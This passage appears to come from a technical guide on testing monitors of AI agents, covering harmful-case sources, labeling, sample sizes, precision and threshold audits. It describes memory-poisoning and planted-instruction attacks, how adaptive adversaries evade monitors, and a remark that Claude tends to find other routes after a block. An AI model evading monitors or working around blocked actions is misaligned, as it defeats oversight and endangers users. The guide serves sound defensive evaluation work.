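Harmful cases can come from real incidents, from agents that misbehave during experiments, or from outside authors. Each source overrepresents some kinds of harm.

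Incidents over-represent harm that somebody noticed, and they are unevenly spread across kinds of harm. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detector in use on a company's AI agents, reports that leaks of secrets, credentials and data are relatively common in production, while other kinds of attack are exceedingly rare. That distribution suits the engineers, whose claim is about credentials, but a developer testing for a rarer harm may find no incidents.

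Researchers can get more cases by prompting an agent to misbehave, though METR warns that such examples are often too obvious. They can also give an agent ordinary tasks and keep the sessions that go wrong. This avoids staging but produces few cases, and the choice of tasks determines what they look like. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks and failed 71, mostly by leaving the work wrong or unfinished rather than by doing harm. At one threshold the alarm caught 42% of the failures. It caught 61% in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in media-player or document tasks. If the benchmark had included more browser tasks, the overall figure would have been lower.

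Outside authors over-represent harms that are easy to imagine and write down. If they use a language model to produce many variants of a few originals, the variants may also be too easy to classify. About a quarter of Shire and Kim's main test set consists of such variants. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.997 on the variants and 0.983 on prompts from real sources, so they treat the second figure as their main result.

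It makes sense to use all three sources and publish a result for each, because a pooled figure depends on how many cases come from each source. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of leaks taken from incidents, 90% of those that researchers elicited, and 80% of those that outsiders wrote. Its overall recall is 80.4% if the corpus has 30, 70 and 150 of these cases respectively, but 70.8% if it has 150, 70 and 30.

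### Ordinary work and matched cases

The engineers' second figure is about ordinary sessions, so the benign cases should be a random sample of the traffic the monitor will see. Other benign cases measure a different rate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) gives an example from its own detector, which looks for agents that send out private data after an attacker has planted text in their memory. The first version of the paper measured false positives on sessions in which an attack had failed. The researchers then preregistered a follow-up test on benign sessions, in which agents recalled facts such as a project deadline and emailed them to a colleague. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending something. The attack requires that sequence, but an assistant with a memory also normally works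 that way. The false-positive rate therefore depended on how often each language model consulted its memory before sending something.

Matched benign cases need their own false-positive rate. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts mentioned earlier, but only 1.2% of the benign prompts in their main test set. The rate a customer would see depends on how much of their traffic resembles each group. If 5% of it resembled the security prompts and the rest resembled the main set's benign prompts, the classifier would flag about 2.7% of it. At 20%, it would flag about 7.2%.

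A simple list of forbidden phrases shows the same split, flagging none of the benign prompts in the main test set but 23% of the deliberately difficult ones. A developer who published only the first result would appear to have eliminated false alarms.

### Labels, and detectors that answer a narrower question

At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 2,000 live sessions will contain about 20 harmful ones. If nobody labels these as harmful, a perfect monitor that flags all 20 will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%, the most the engineers' claim allows. Reviewers therefore need to read every flagged session, mixed with unflagged ones so that they can't tell which were flagged.

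How often reviewers agree depends on what they are asked to judge. When a second person relabelled 200 of Shire and Kim's difficult prompts without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels matched for 99.5% of prompts on whether the prompt was benign, but for only 75.5% on whether it was related to security.

A detector can also measure something narrower than what is claimed for it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) studied this problem in detectors that check traces for signs of careful work. They gave agents school mathematics problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on about 15% of calls. One detector reported whether the agent had verified a result, which it defined as running the same calculation again. But agents often replaced the wrong value with the right one and carried on without a second call or a comment.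 Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 57% of the faults whose effect could be traced, and Mistral Large 3 in 85%. The detector recorded no verification, which was correct under its definition, but a reader would conclude that the agents had not noticed the error. The detector also counted it as verification when agents stuck in a loop repeated a call for no reason.

One of the researchers reviewed 81 of these verification labels and agreed with 67, or 83%. But the reviewer had found no verification in 75 of the 81 traces, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected from chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.29. Two other people who labelled a random sample without seeing earlier labels agreed with each other no better. If people can't agree on what counts as verification in a trace,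 a detector's score for finding it can't be reliable.

A second detector agreed with the reviewer on all 19 traces where a comparison was possible. The researchers call this result an upper bound because they had revised the detector after the first review of those traces, which makes it an in-sample score for a labelling tool. A team that uses automatic labels to grade its monitor could, without noticing, make the same mistake of scoring its labelling tool on traces used to revise it.

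The engineers should base their definition of a leak on the wording of their claim, without looking at the monitor's rules, so that the labels don't have the same gaps as the rules.

Some sessions have no usable label because, for example, the log stops before the agent finishes or doesn't record whether an upload succeeded. Scoring these as ordinary failures can badly distort the result. In a chemistry task, Adeniji and colleagues found that one model was right on 52% of runs if they counted server faults as wrong answers, and on 97% of the runs that the server handled properly. A tester evaluating a monitor can report a range. If the monitor caught 200 of 240 labelled leaks and ten more sessions are undecidable, its recall is 83% on the labelled leaks, but could be as low as 80% if all ten were leaks it missed or as high as 84% if all ten were leaks it caught.

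CAISI has several language models review the same transcripts and looks at the cases where they disagree, because these often reveal an unclear rule. It also gives the reviewers examples of what does and doesn't count, and stores human labels to check later versions of the process. The engineers and the tester can do the same on practice sessions before the real test.

### What counts as one case

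Shire and Kim treat each original prompt and all its paraphrased or disguised versions as one family, and put the whole family into just one of the training, validation and test sets. Monitor developers can do the same with traces that share an incident report, a template or a generator. Otherwise the test set will contain close variants of cases that the engineers have already patched.

Families also affect the statistics. Suppose the engineers' tester has *n* harmful cases in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*. The cases are then worth about

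*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 246 cases in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the cases are worth about 45. Writing more variants hardly helps. At that correlation, 25 templates can never be worth more than 50 independent cases, even if each one produces a thousand traces. New templates are a much better use of an author's time.

### How many cases

The method that gave an upper bound for Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios also works for false alarms. If a monitor raises none in *n* independent benign sessions, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is the value of *f* at which (1 − *f*)ⁿ equals 5%. Zero false alarms in 100 sessions is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 3%, three times what the engineers' claim allows.

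To estimate recall *r* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

For a recall of 80% and a margin of five points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cases.

| What the test should show | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate below 5%, if there are no false alarms | 59 |
| False-positive rate below 1%, if there are no false alarms | 299 |
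| False-positive rate below 0.1%, if there are no false alarms | 2,995 |
| Recall of 80%, to within 10 points | 62 |
| Recall of 80%, to within 5 points | 246 |
| Recall of 80%, to within 2 points | 1,537 |

The first three rows give minimum test sizes, and a good monitor can easily fail a test that small. If its true false-positive rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the third row, it has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 sessions without a false alarm. To give such a monitor a fair chance of passing, a tester needs several times as many sessions and a rule that allows a few false alarms.

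Harmful cases take much more work to collect than ordinary sessions. Somebody has to find, elicit or write every harmful case, while ordinary sessions accumulate by themselves, and reviewers need to read only the flagged ones and some others for comparison. A team with little money can therefore estimate the false-positive rate fairly precisely and accept a wide interval for recall.

### From error rates to precision

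The two error rates don't tell a customer how many alerts will be worth reading, because precision also depends on prevalence. In the formula given earlier, correct alerts are proportional to *rp* and false ones to *f*(1 − *p*). Dividing the correct alerts by the false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

correct alerts per false alert = (*r* / *f*) × (*p* / (1 − *p*))

The first factor depends on the monitor and the second on the customer's traffic. For the engineers' patched monitor, with the true recall of 76% and false-positive rate of 9.6% assumed earlier, the first factor is 0.76/0.096, or 7.9. At 1% prevalence the second is 1/99, so the monitor raises about 12.5 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.4%.

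| Prevalence | Precision with 76% recall and 9.6% false positives | Precision with 80% recall and 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 46.8% | 89.9% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

A monitor that only just meets the engineers' claim would still give more false alerts than true ones at 1% prevalence. Perfect recall would raise the patched monitor's precision only from 7.4% to 9.5%. To make half its alerts correct at its present recall, the engineers would have to cut its false-positive rate from 9.6% to below 0.8%.

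A small benign sample leaves precision very uncertain. With no false alarms in 100 sessions, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 3%, so at 1% prevalence and 76% recall, precision could be anywhere from 100% down to about 20%. Precision also depends on which benign cases are chosen. At 2% prevalence, Abbasi and colleagues could move one detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7% just by changing the share of difficult benign sessions.

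Precision in real use also depends on what people count as correct. In the deployment that *ADR* describes, analysts judged 34% of alerts to be true detections of malicious activity and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% were true detections of activity that wasn't malicious, mostly by the company's own security testers. Precision is 51% if those count as correct and 34% if they don't. Neither figure could come from the detector's benchmark, because its developers did not design it to match how often each kind of incident occurs.

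### Gao's audit of thresholds

The results so far rest on the assumption that the monitor will have the same false-positive rate in use as it had when the engineers chose its threshold. Gao's October 2026 audit tested this for monitors that read a model's activations. One monitor in the audit, mentioned earlier, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases.

Gao covered four prediction tasks: whether a text describes a high-stakes situation, whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent in AgentDojo will carry out a planted instruction, and whether a web agent will fail a task in customer-management software. For each task, he compared monitors that used activations, monitors that used only visible information such as the text, and joint monitors that used both.

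Gao chose the thresholds on benign cases that he had kept out of both the training data and the test. Suppose there are 59 such cases and the monitor raises an alarm only on scores above their highest score. Its true false-positive rate can exceed 5% only if none of the 59 scores fell in the top 5% of all benign scores, and the chance of that is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A 5% limit at 95% confidence therefore requires at least 59 independent benign cases. With 100 cases, Gao could use the second-highest score as the threshold for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

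The table shows the joint monitors, with the AgentDojo monitor that caught nothing in its own row.

| Task | AUROC | 5% limit: false positives, caught | 10% limit: false positives, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes text | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
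| Web agent | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors for the first two tasks were useful, although neither reached Gao's target of 80% detection. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms gave 18.7% with the main activation monitor (14 of 75 cases) and 20.0% with the joint one (15 of 75). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Both sets came from the same benchmark but had different user tasks, and that difference was probably enough to raise the false alarm rate.

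The monitor detected none of the 38 cases, but with a sample that small, the 95% upper bound on its detection rate is still about 8%. Gao labels the result as having insufficient support because the sample was two cases short of his minimum, and he didn't add cases to reach it.

For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed to support even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. His procedure therefore sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. He declines to report this as a false-positive rate of zero, which would be true but uninformative.

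The audit also includes a case where the monitor with the higher AUROC was the worse alarm. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-positive limit it caught 81.1% instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. He had already seen the test results when he tried this, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse, so the case shows only that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

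False alarms also build up over repeated checks of the same task. At 5% per independent check, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from the 40% given earlier for ten checks to 64.2% for twenty. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which reduces the problem somewhat. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agent calls that leak information, using a threshold that flagged 5% of benign calls. Independent flags would have affected about 69% of sessions, but the actual flags affected 59%, so an operator who halts a session at the first flag would still halt most of them. If the claim is about sessions, the threshold should therefore be set on whole sessions.

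Recall also depends on the unit. When Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results with one attempt per case and a new threshold, the monitor based on visible information caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 when he pooled ten attempts.

Gao's AgentDojo and web tests used one small language model and one layer of its activations, and the AgentDojo test used one kind of attack. He doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. His thresholds limit only the average false-positive rate, so the rate for any one group of users can exceed the limit. At the 5% limit, the AgentDojo monitor based on visible information flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

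Kumar and colleagues set their thresholds in a similar way, using only successful runs. To check the method, they randomly divided these runs into three parts, used one to fit the alarm, one to set the threshold and one to measure false alarms, and repeated this 200 times. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the measured rate exceeded the limit in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% that the method permits. But the false-alarm rate tripled when they applied the alarm to runs in which a stronger model did the planning. The guarantee on false alarms holds only while the agent and its work stay the same, and it does not cover recall. At the 10% limit, the alarm missed more than half the failures.

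### Accidents, fixed attacks and adversaries who adapt

The cases in a fixed test don't change in response to the monitor, but an adversary can change tactics after each failure. Recall on fixed cases is therefore an upper bound on detection, because the adversary can use the same methods as the test and evade the monitor at least as often, or switch to something that works better. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of each of nine kinds of attack and 20% of a tenth. With equal numbers of each, its recall is 87.5%, but an adversary who discovers the tenth kind will face a detection rate of 20%.

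Repeated attempts help the adversary even if it learns nothing from them. If the monitor catches 90% of attempts independently and one success is enough, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one gets through. An operator can reduce that chance by shutting the adversary out after the first alert, so the claim should include what happens after an alert.

The upper bound on recall assumes an adversary at least as capable as the people who wrote the test, and sampling error can push the measured figure in either direction. The bound doesn't apply to the false-positive rate, which is measured on ordinary users. They aren't trying to defeat the monitor, so the rate stays valid as long as their work doesn't change.

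Developers rarely test detectors against attackers who adapt. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited did so. Shire and Kim state that their attackers are static and that adaptive ones are outside their scope. Kumar and colleagues measured recall on an agent that wasn't trying to avoid the alarm, and warn that an agent with a reason to avoid it could easily suppress several of the signals. They claim only to oversee agents that fail unintentionally, and recommend never training an agent against its own monitor.

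A fixed test represents accidents better than deliberate attacks, because an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't searching for gaps in the detector. But when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to finish the task, and that way might be just as harmful and harder for the classifier to detect. So a test of accidents should let the agent continue after a block if the product allows it.

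To test against adaptation, the tester gives skilled people a goal, a limited number of attempts and a stated amount of information about the monitor. The result is still an upper bound, since someone with more time might do better. But it is usually a more realistic one, provided the report states the limits. These invented claims show how the wording should differ:

| What the claim covers | Example |
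|---|---|
| Accidents | The monitor flagged 80% of sessions in which the agent leaked credentials while trying to do its job. |
| Fixed attacks | The monitor flagged 80% of sessions in which the agent obeyed one of 150 planted instructions, whose authors had no access to the monitor. |
| Adaptive attacks | Two testers who could see the monitor's verdicts had a week and 500 attempts. They achieved 12 of their 20 goals without an alert. |

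### A test plan for the engineers' monitor

Before the full test, the engineers should run the frozen monitor on 100 ordinary sessions that they have never used and will not use again. If its true false-positive rate is 9.6%, there is only about a 1% chance of three or fewer false alarms, so this check will almost certainly reveal the problem. If the monitor passes, the full test could proceed as follows.

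| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | On coding sessions with shell, file and web access, this version flags at least 80% of those in which the agent sends credentials to an outside host, and at most 1% of ordinary sessions. |
| Scope | Accidents and fixed attacks. The claim excludes adversaries who adapt. |
| Unit | One session. An alert counts as a catch only if it concerns the credentials and comes before they leave. |
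| Harmful cases | 250 sessions, each from a different family: 30 from other organisations' incidents, 70 elicited from agents, and 150 by outside authors. |
| Ordinary cases | 2,000 sessions drawn at random from customers' traffic, each from a different project. If there are too few projects, the tester widens the interval to allow for related sessions. |
| Matched cases | One benign match for each harmful session. The tester reports these separately and doesn't use them to decide on the 1% claim. |
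| Threshold | The engineers set it on at least 299 other ordinary sessions, then freeze it. |
| Labels | Two reviewers work from a written definition and don't see the monitor's verdicts. They read all the harmful and matched sessions, every flagged ordinary session, and an equal number of unflagged ones. |
| Custody | An outside tester holds the cases and runs the monitor once. |
| Decision on recall | 213 or more catches support the claim, and 187 or fewer refute it. Anything between leaves it unsettled. |
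| Decision on false positives | 11 or fewer false alarms support the claim, and 29 or more refute it. Anything between leaves it unsettled. |
| Report | All counts with 95% intervals, recall for each source of harmful cases, the number of undecidable sessions, and precision at 10%, 1% and 0.1% prevalence. |

A monitor with a true recall of 85% has only an even chance of reaching 213 catches, while one with 90% will almost certainly reach that number. The engineers' patched monitor, at 76% recall, would catch about 190 of the 250 and raise about 190 false alarms on the ordinary sessions. That many false alarms would refute the 1% claim, and 190 catches would be too few to support the 80% claim.
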